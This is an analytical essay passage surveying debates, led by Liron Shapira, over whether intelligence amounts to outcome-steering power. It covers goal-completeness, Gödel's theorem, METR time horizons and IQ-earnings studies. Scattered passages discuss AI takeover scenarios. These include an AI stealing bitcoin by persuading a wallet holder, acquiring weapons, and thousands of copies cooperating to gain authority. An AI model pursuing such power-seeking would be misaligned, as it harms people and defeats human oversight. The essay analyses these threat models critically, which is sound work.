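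One chapter of the debate is about whether humans are already "fully cooked" as general optimizers. Shapira's closing statement amounts to a firm no, and he blames our lack of nanotechnology on how slowly human brains work. Pope agreed that much smarter things could exist, but he wasn't sure that anything could *learn* vastly better than a human. He pointed out that GPT-4 picks up new things far more easily after training than before, but only because of what it has already learned. This distinction between being smarter and learning better weakens Shapira's argument from genes, because a genome specifies a newborn's brain and none of the physics an adult will know. But it offers little reassurance about a finished system, because by then what matters is how well the system performs, not how it got there.

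Shapira said that Pope looks inside the box, while he himself studies it from outside. His definition also takes the outside view, since it covers only what a system achieves. It would let him recognize a superintelligence, but knowing whether a particular kind of training will produce one requires looking inside.

### Goal-completeness

Two months after the debate, Shapira published *Goal Completeness Is Like Turing Completeness for AGI*, his fullest argument that AI development leads to general optimizers. An AI is goal-complete if it can take an arbitrary goal as input and output actions that "effectively steer the future toward that goal". He modelled the term on Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete machine can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.

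The arcade game Breakout ran in 1976 on a circuit board built only for that game. Today a game console, a microwave oven and an electric toothbrush all contain a general-purpose processor controlled by software. Shapira argues that someone who understood computation could have predicted this in the 1970s, because all these devices process information and a general-purpose processor can do that for any of them. He expects AI to converge in the same way on a general engine for achieving goals, plus a short statement of the goal. When people said in 2023 that language models could only answer questions similar to their training data, he compared this to objecting in 1976 that you can't play the later game Doom inside Breakout.

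Goal-completeness adds a claim about structure to the definition of intelligence as optimization power. A system could steer well toward one built-in goal and be useless for any other, as a chess engine is. In a goal-complete system, the goal is separate from the machinery, so someone could redirect the system's full ability by changing the goal. In the December 2023 interview, Shapira said that the difference between aiming at heaven and aiming at hell might be "a few sentences of English".

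A reader of the post objected that no system can be good at arbitrary goals. The "no free lunch" theorems show that, averaged over all possible goals, no search method beats blind guessing. If a prize is behind one of four doors and you know nothing about where it is, no order of opening the doors is better on average than any other. But a goal-complete system receives the goal as input, which is like being told which door to open. The objection does show that "arbitrary" can't mean every possible goal, because most goals specify a position for every atom in the universe, and a human would do no better at these than a monkey. Shapira replied that most Turing machines produce uselessly long strings of random digits, and nobody thinks this makes Turing-completeness meaningless.

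The same reader pointed out that a machine taking random actions forever would eventually achieve any goal, so the definition depends mostly on the word "effectively". Shapira accepted that such a machine is a degenerate case. The analogy with Turing-completeness is therefore looser than it looks, because goal-completeness comes in degrees, while a machine either is Turing-complete or isn't. Measuring the degree of goal-completeness raises all the same problems as measuring optimization power.

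A computer engineer objected that general-purpose chips replaced special circuits because they were cheap and reliable, whereas AI is unreliable, so sensible engineers would put a narrower system in charge of anything important. The engineer had seen a water heater whose designer added a thermal fuse in case the chip failed to switch off the heat. Shapira expected goal-complete AI to be at least as reliable as narrow AI and to outperform it. If he is wrong about reliability, the history of computer chips is no reason to expect AI to converge on general systems.

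### Deutsch's threshold

Shapira's post treats humans as already goal-complete, which invites the objection that a superintelligence would only be a faster human with a better memory. This would follow if minds were like Turing-complete machines, which can all run the same programs and differ only in speed and memory. The physicist David Deutsch holds a similar view. He calls humans "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind could understand.

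In 2026, Lumpenspace compared the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a rat. Shapira answered that humans have passed a threshold of generality, since a rat can't wonder what the world will be like in a hundred years. Lumpenspace called it "an incredible coincidence" that the threshold lies just below us, but it is less of a coincidence if only creatures above the threshold can discuss it.

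Lumpenspace made a stronger argument after Shapira answered his mouse-and-cheese objection by granting the mouse a little universal reasoning. In that case, Lumpenspace replied, reasoning is something you either have or lack, and a superintelligence "is not much far away from us". Shapira answered that humans are universal, but that better thinkers could still crush us "like ants". He thinks Deutsch overlooks the second idea because he is so taken with the first.

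Shapira had given his reasons in 2023, when an interviewer asked whether a powerful AI could do anything that a human with unlimited time and memory couldn't. He imagined giving a textbook on electromagnetism to a prisoner who struggles with hypotheticals, and said he himself would be almost as lost with five-dimensional shapes. He could follow the rules on paper, he said, but then he would be "a monkey working out the rules of a Turing machine", and the intelligence would belong to the algorithm.

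The prisoner is a poor example, because Deutsch could say that he lacks interest or schooling rather than the right kind of brain. In the second example, a human with a pencil would admittedly get the answer eventually, but that could take a very long time. A person doing one step a second would need about 114 million years to do what a computer performing a trillion steps a second does in an hour.

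Even if Deutsch's claim is true, it therefore hardly limits the power to steer outcomes. The claim concerns what a mind could understand with unlimited time, whereas steering depends on what it can work out in the time available. A mind like a good engineer's, but a thousand times faster, would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Its experiments wouldn't speed up as much, so it wouldn't get a year's results in that time, but it would still have a huge advantage over ordinary engineers. People can also add speed and memory by using computers, but universality doesn't guarantee that they will keep control of the best ones.

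Universality in the computing sense is also easy to achieve. CSS, the language used to style web pages, is Turing-complete, and Lumpenspace said the same of a machine that punches tape, yet neither steers outcomes. Deutsch's claim would rule out a plan that humans could never understand, but that would help only if they had time to study the plan before the AI carried it out.

### Physical limits and boring goals

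Lumpenspace agreed with Shapira that AI could become superhuman in every relevant respect. He rejected Yudkowsky's scenario in which microscopic robots spread unseen and kill everyone at the same moment. Such robots would have to communicate, he said, and the radio spectrum has room for only so many signals. He also argued that some information is unobtainable at any level of intelligence. Even with sensors every metre across the Earth and the best supercomputer, he said, you could predict local weather only a month ahead. He noted that even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen has to obey the rules of chess.

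Shapira gave up on "the same second" and settled for the same week. His answer about the weather was better: a superintelligence might not need to predict the weather if it could push it into a less chaotic pattern. A thermostat does this on a small scale, since it can keep a room at 20 degrees next month without a forecast. But this kind of control takes energy and equipment, and Shapira didn't show that an AI would have enough of either. He also argued that one can be confident a problem is solvable without being able to solve it. That is sometimes true, but the confidence needs support, such as a working example in nature. Shapira mentioned swarms of insects, which are a partial example, though Lumpenspace replied that insects die.

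Their larger disagreement was about goal-completeness. Lumpenspace denies that anything could have "godlike means" and "insect-like ends". He sees goals becoming more varied and easier to change from thermostats to mice to people, so he thinks no superintelligence would fill the universe with paperclips, because it would find that too boring. Shapira asked where the boredom would come from if nobody had programmed it in.

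Lumpenspace also argued that an agent devoted to making paperclips would lose to one devoted to becoming more intelligent. Shapira replied that the first agent would also seek intelligence, because it would help it make paperclips. He said that even if all he wanted was a billion-dollar mansion, he would still want to become a better businessman than Jeff Bezos. This seems right, and it leaves the second agent with little of the advantage that Lumpenspace's argument relies on.

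His best evidence was contraception. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people use birth control, so a process that selects for one thing can create minds that want something else. If the same happens with AI, engineers can't count on giving a superintelligence whatever goal they like, and goal-completeness may be false of the strongest systems. But such a system could still be extremely good at achieving its goals, even though nobody had chosen them.

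### Longer tasks

Both guests granted that a far stronger optimizer is possible, so much depends on how quickly and how broadly AI is improving. Ordinary benchmarks measure this poorly. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post from August 2026, argues that a higher score can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measures AI ability in hours of human work. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. A ten-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for ten hours or can be trusted with a ten-hour job.

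The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In its November 2026 report on how well models can do AI research and development, METR gave horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* had found the same rate in early 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November 2026.

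These figures show rapidly growing depth, mostly in one field. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the tasks are software engineering, although people share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. Software, like chess, is unusually easy to check, because you can run a program and see whether it works. Pope's account predicts fast progress in such a field, since every test run supplies data that separates good work from bad. However, METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score automatically.

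In 2023, Shapira said he would be much less worried if an AI became a better chief executive or general problem solver than humans and then didn't "foom", his word for improving itself explosively. He thought at the time that GPT-5 might be powerful enough to be dangerous. METR's figures can't show whether any model has reached the level where his test would begin, because software tasks don't measure how well a model would run a company.

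## Is intelligence the same as power? Alexander Campbell, Yann LeCun and Dwarkesh Patel

Alexander Campbell argues that superhuman intelligence doesn't necessarily bring vast power and that Gödel's incompleteness theorem "ensures AI can't get too powerful", according to Shapira's summary of their August 2023 debate. Shapira strongly disagrees. Campbell founded Rose AI, a data company, after working as a quantitative trader at Lehman Brothers and the hedge fund Bridgewater. Shapira released the recording of the debate in March 2025 as *Gödel's Theorem Says Intelligence ≠ Power?*

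The first claim is modest, since one powerless genius is enough to prove it. The second would largely settle the argument about doom, because a theorem has no exceptions.

### What Gödel's theorem limits

The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms can prove every truth about whole numbers, if the axioms cover basic arithmetic and a computer could list them. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2024) explains the proof for beginners. It adapts the old puzzle "This sentence is false." Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. This let him write a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to "This sentence is unprovable." If the axioms proved it, the existence of that proof would contradict the sentence, and the axioms would be inconsistent. Consistent axioms therefore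 can't prove the sentence, and it is true because it means only that they can't prove it.

It follows that no algorithm can decide the truth of every statement of arithmetic. The online essay *Gödel's Theorem* adds, "And that is all", and lists the claim that artificial intelligence is impossible among the common fallacies about the result.

The theorem does mean that an AI told to give a correct verdict on every statement of arithmetic would fail, but hardly any goal requires this. To steer well, a system needs good estimates of what its actions will lead to, and it can have those without proofs. Engineers calculate a bridge's load, test the steel and add a safety margin, rather than deriving the bridge's safety from axioms. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without proving that its moves were the best.

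The limit also applies to human mathematicians, unless human thought does something that no computer could. The physicist Roger Penrose argues from Gödel's theorem that it does, but Shapira rejects this argument in *Roger Penrose is WRONG about Gödel's Theorem and AI Consciousness*. Even if Penrose is right, that does little to help Campbell's argument, because Kasparov lost to a machine without this extra ability.

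A better argument for Campbell might start from Gödel's second theorem, that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. An AI that insisted on proving its successor's reasoning sound before building it could find itself unable to proceed. But AI companies release new models without such a proof, and an AI could do the same.

Shapira accepts that intelligence has limits. In *Live Q&A*, a livestream of 24 April 2026, he called Gödel's theorem one "ceiling" and P versus NP another. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. It gives a ceiling only if the answer is no. He guessed that a superintelligence would never break some kinds of encryption. His clearest case was the one-time pad, in which two people share a secret list of random numbers and use each number once to shift one letter of a message. An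 eavesdropper who intercepts the letters QXJ can't work out the message, however intelligent they are, because one possible pad turns the letters into YES, another turns them into NAY, and nothing in the letters shows which pad was used.

Shapira still doesn't think encryption would hold an AI back, because the AI could steal bitcoin as human thieves do, by persuading somebody to give up the wallet. He is right that a theorem usually rules out only one way to achieve an outcome. But persuasion would work only if the AI could reach that person and win them over, which mathematics can't settle.

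### Goal-to-action mapping and the outcome pump

About fifteen minutes of the fifty-minute Campbell debate are about two of Shapira's favourite ideas, goal-to-action mapping and the outcome pump. A goal-to-action mapper takes a goal, such as being in Paris by Friday, and returns an action to achieve it, such as booking a particular flight. Yudkowsky's original outcome pump, from 2007, was an imaginary time machine that keeps resetting the world until the outcome you asked for happens. If you ask it to get your mother out of a burning building, it might keep resetting the world until an explosion throws her out.

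The pump never thinks or plans, so it illustrates Yudkowsky's point that a machine needn't count as intelligent to be dangerous. It is less useful against Campbell, because the pump has vast power by definition. Shapira sometimes describes a weaker pump that only identifies the best action, which is much closer to what an AI could be. This version doesn't refute Campbell's first claim, since even the best available action may not be any good. A prisoner with a perfect goal-to-action mapper might learn that the best escape plan has a one-in-a-million chance of working.

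Under Yudkowsky's formula, the available actions limit how much optimization an agent can exert. Suppose an agent chooses once among four actions, each with a different result, and the baseline is a random choice. However brilliant the agent is, it can exert at most 2 bits of optimization, because its favourite result is one of four. A second agent has 1,024 such actions. If it is only competent and gets one of its 64 favourite results, it exerts 4 bits, twice the first agent's maximum.

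Time and language can both make up for a weak position. Ten choices in a row among four actions can lead to more than a million different results, which raises the maximum to 20 bits. An AI that only produces text has a practically endless choice of messages, but how far it can steer depends partly on what people allow. If everyone ignores its messages, they all have the same result and the AI has no power. If people run the code it writes, follow its advice and let it move money, its messages have very different results and it can steer a great deal.

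Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist, pressed Shapira on this step in *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate*. Shapira had said that an AI would have "the engine that can do anything", always one turn of the steering wheel away from something terrible, and that there would soon be a superintelligence with 1,000 nuclear weapons. Israetel asked how on earth it would get them. The question is fair, because an engine moves a car only if something connects it to the wheels, and Shapira's metaphor assumes that connection.

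### LeCun's boss

In the April 2026 livestream, a viewer asked how "load-bearing" the assumption is that optimization is equivalent to intelligence. Shapira called this a semantic distinction. He granted, for the sake of argument, that human IQ has nothing to do with steering outcomes. Even then, he said, "outcome-steering power is dangerous" and AIs are on course to get more of it, whatever people want to think about intelligence.

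He didn't believe what he had granted, however, and argued against it. He attributed the opposite view to Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta. As Shapira retells it, LeCun's famous example is that the boss of a company often has a lower IQ than its employees. Shapira answered by asking whether you have ever worked for somebody with an IQ of 80. He thinks clever people overlook how much their IQ helps them because everyone around them has a high IQ too, much as rich people wonder why others care so much about money. He added that average income rises steadily with IQ, so if you know only that one person has a higher IQ than another, you should guess that the first also earns more.

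Research on military conscripts bears on both claims, because several Nordic countries tested nearly all their young men and researchers can match the scores to later earnings. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, used the records of 59,000 Swedish men and found a strong overall relationship between ability and wages. Above about €60,000 a year, however, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, or roughly 115 on an IQ scale. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. According to Linköping University (2023), cognitive ability also did not explain differences in prestige among successful occupations, from accountants to judges and members of parliament.

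The plateau may be specific to Sweden. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway and found instead that ability rose most steeply among the highest earners. According to the abstract, which Cowen (2024) quotes in *IQ matters more at the very top*, the top 1% of earners scored a full standard deviation above median earners, and the lowest scores were almost absent among top earners. The second finding supports Shapira's remark about the boss with an IQ of 80. In an earlier note on the Finnish data, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), Terviö called the reason for the difference from Sweden a mystery.

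Even the Swedish result is compatible with Shapira's claim that cleverer people earn more on average. The Swedish researchers looked at how clever the people at each level of earnings are. Cleverer people could earn more on average even if the top earners included only a few very clever men and many who were well connected or lucky. Terviö looked at the Finnish data both ways and found that average earnings rose with test scores across the whole range, as Shapira would expect.

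LeCun's example starts from people in high positions rather than from intelligent people. In the Finnish data, the top 1% of earners had an average score at the 80th percentile of everyone tested, so roughly one man in five scored higher than a typical member of this group. If a boss with that score had a hundred employees of ordinary ability, about twenty would outscore him, and more would if the company hired mainly engineers. Bosses with cleverer staff should therefore be common even where IQ and income are correlated, so LeCun's example is not evidence against the correlation.

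The Finnish army also gives conscripts 218 yes-or-no questions about traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation. These scores rose with earnings in much the same way as the cognitive scores did, although the correlation between the two tests was only 0.41. Shapira's definition is compatible with this result, because if confidence and leadership help people get what they want, they are part of optimization power, and IQ is an incomplete measure of it. But then an AI's success on cognitive tests is also an incomplete measure of its optimization power.

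Income is a rough measure of the ability to steer outcomes. University of Amsterdam (2023), reporting the Swedish study, gives luck and the social environment into which someone is born as likely reasons for high pay. When Shapira imagined a critic objecting that people with high incomes might be unable to steer outcomes, he answered only "give it up". He then joked that LeCun, who had raised a billion dollars on leaving Meta, was a better optimizer than he was, until you compared their YouTube subscribers. Which of them ranks higher depends on how you weight different goals, a problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised.

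### Patel's Stalin

Three weeks after that livestream, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), an essay on the same confusion. He describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, which is nearly Shapira's definition. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

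Patel argues that if intelligence is defined more narrowly, as skill with abstract concepts, it has little to do with power, because physicists don't run the world. He thinks people have been misled by games such as Go and Diplomacy, which are designed to reward strategic reasoning. In his view, real power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because the American government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people regard that government as legitimate.

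Patel accepts that intelligence gives groups power. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalist means, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world.

The obvious defence of the definition is to compare agents with equal resources. A president can achieve more than a physicist because a president commands an army and a budget. To compare their intelligence, you would give both the same office and see who achieved more. Yudkowsky's measure already allows for this through its baseline and his division by resources.

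For Stalin, the answer depends on when you equalize. In 1940 he controlled the police, the army and the economy of a huge country, and many people in his position could have got what they wanted, so his success as a ruler then is weak evidence of his ability. But he was a cobbler's son and had to win that position against rivals, including Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army and was a far better speaker. If you equalize in the early 1920s, when the leading Bolsheviks had comparable positions, Stalin looks like an exceptionally strong optimizer in party politics.

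Even that is weaker evidence than it seems, because somebody had to win. If 1,024 people enter a knockout tournament in which a coin toss decides every match, the champion wins ten times in a row without any skill, yet this counts as 10 bits by the formula. To separate skill from luck, you would have to watch the champion in other contests, as the "cross-domain" condition requires. Stalin did badly in at least one, when he dismissed repeated warnings that Germany would invade in June 1941. He was a formidable politician, but you can accept the definition without calling him the most intelligent person in history.

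Shapira doesn't seem to have replied to Patel. *Anthropic's New Hire Should Worry*, his livestream six days after Patel's essay, has no chapter about it. His closest statement to the equal-resources defence is a comment under *Goal Completeness Is Like Turing Completeness for AGI*, where he wrote that some goals require giving a person control over more resources than other goals do.

The defence saves the definition, but it also implies Campbell's first claim, that intelligence and power are different things. If you must equalize resources before you can compare intelligence, an AI could have a great deal of one and little of the other. To argue that a very intelligent AI would be very powerful, Shapira needs a further premise about how it would get money, access and people's cooperation.

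Shapira could reasonably argue that authority is itself an outcome, and that a strong enough optimizer could work toward it as Stalin did. Patel agrees that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay pointed out that an AI also has an advantage no politician has had, because developers can run thousands of nearly identical copies of it, which could pursue the same goals together. A human leader needs authority largely because other people have their own aims and have to be persuaded or paid. Copies of one AI might need much less authority to cooperate, though they would still need computers to run on, and for now people control those.

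Patel's own forecast isn't very reassuring either. If automated firms outcompete all others, their owners will have given AIs authority because it was profitable, without the AIs having to scheme for it. This would probably be slower and easier to see than a sudden takeover, so people would have more chances to stop. But if they didn't, the AIs would end up with the trust and authority that Patel says make up power.

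### Dropping the word

Shapira's offer to talk only about the power to steer outcomes has a precedent. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, grants that "intelligence" has too many connotations. It suggests "efficiency" as a better term, meaning the ability to solve problems "given limited knowledge and resources", but keeps "intelligence" because everyone uses it. Shapira's phrase doesn't mention limited resources, so it applies to Stalin in 1940 regardless of how clever he was.

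Replacing "intelligence" with "outcome-steering power" answers several objections. LeCun's boss may have a lower IQ than the staff but more power to steer the company, and Patel's physicists may be brilliant but have hardly any power. Neither case counts against the claim that outcome-steering power is dangerous, which almost nobody would deny.

People do deny that AIs are getting this power, and the argument that AIs are getting it had relied partly on the word "intelligence". The argument was that AIs are becoming more intelligent and intelligence is the power to steer outcomes, so AIs are gaining that power. But the evidence for the first premise is success at examinations, mathematics and programming, while the second premise uses the word in Shapira's sense. Once he gives up the word, he has to show directly that AIs are getting better at steering the world.

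Patel doubts this for current methods. He says training models on specific, economically valuable tasks like coding makes them smarter in a way that isn't strongly correlated with power. Shapira points to the trend in what models can do, and a chapter of his 1 May livestream, *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?* (2026), is titled "METR's Capability Extrapolation Came True". METR's time horizons measure a kind of steering, since a long task requires a plan and corrections along the way. But in software tasks the model doesn't have to overcome a rival or win anyone over.

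Shapira himself thinks the size of the domain makes a qualitative difference. He said in the April livestream that an AI confined to a single software project feels like a tool, and that one free to act in the whole universe would feel "war-like". If he is right, success inside the project is limited evidence about what would happen outside it. Success at persuasion, negotiation, running a business against competitors or steadily growing a small budget would be much stronger evidence.

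Shapira's own forecasts show how uncertain it can be to predict AI's effects from its abilities. When he began using GPT for customer service in 2023, he laid off some of his staff, concluded that the same would happen across the economy, and bet that unemployment would rise by 2025. "But I was totally wrong", he told viewers in April. He thinks the economy created new jobs as people took on more ambitious projects. He has since bet $500, with 60% confidence, that US unemployment will reach 6.4% by April 2028, up from 4.4% when he made the bet.
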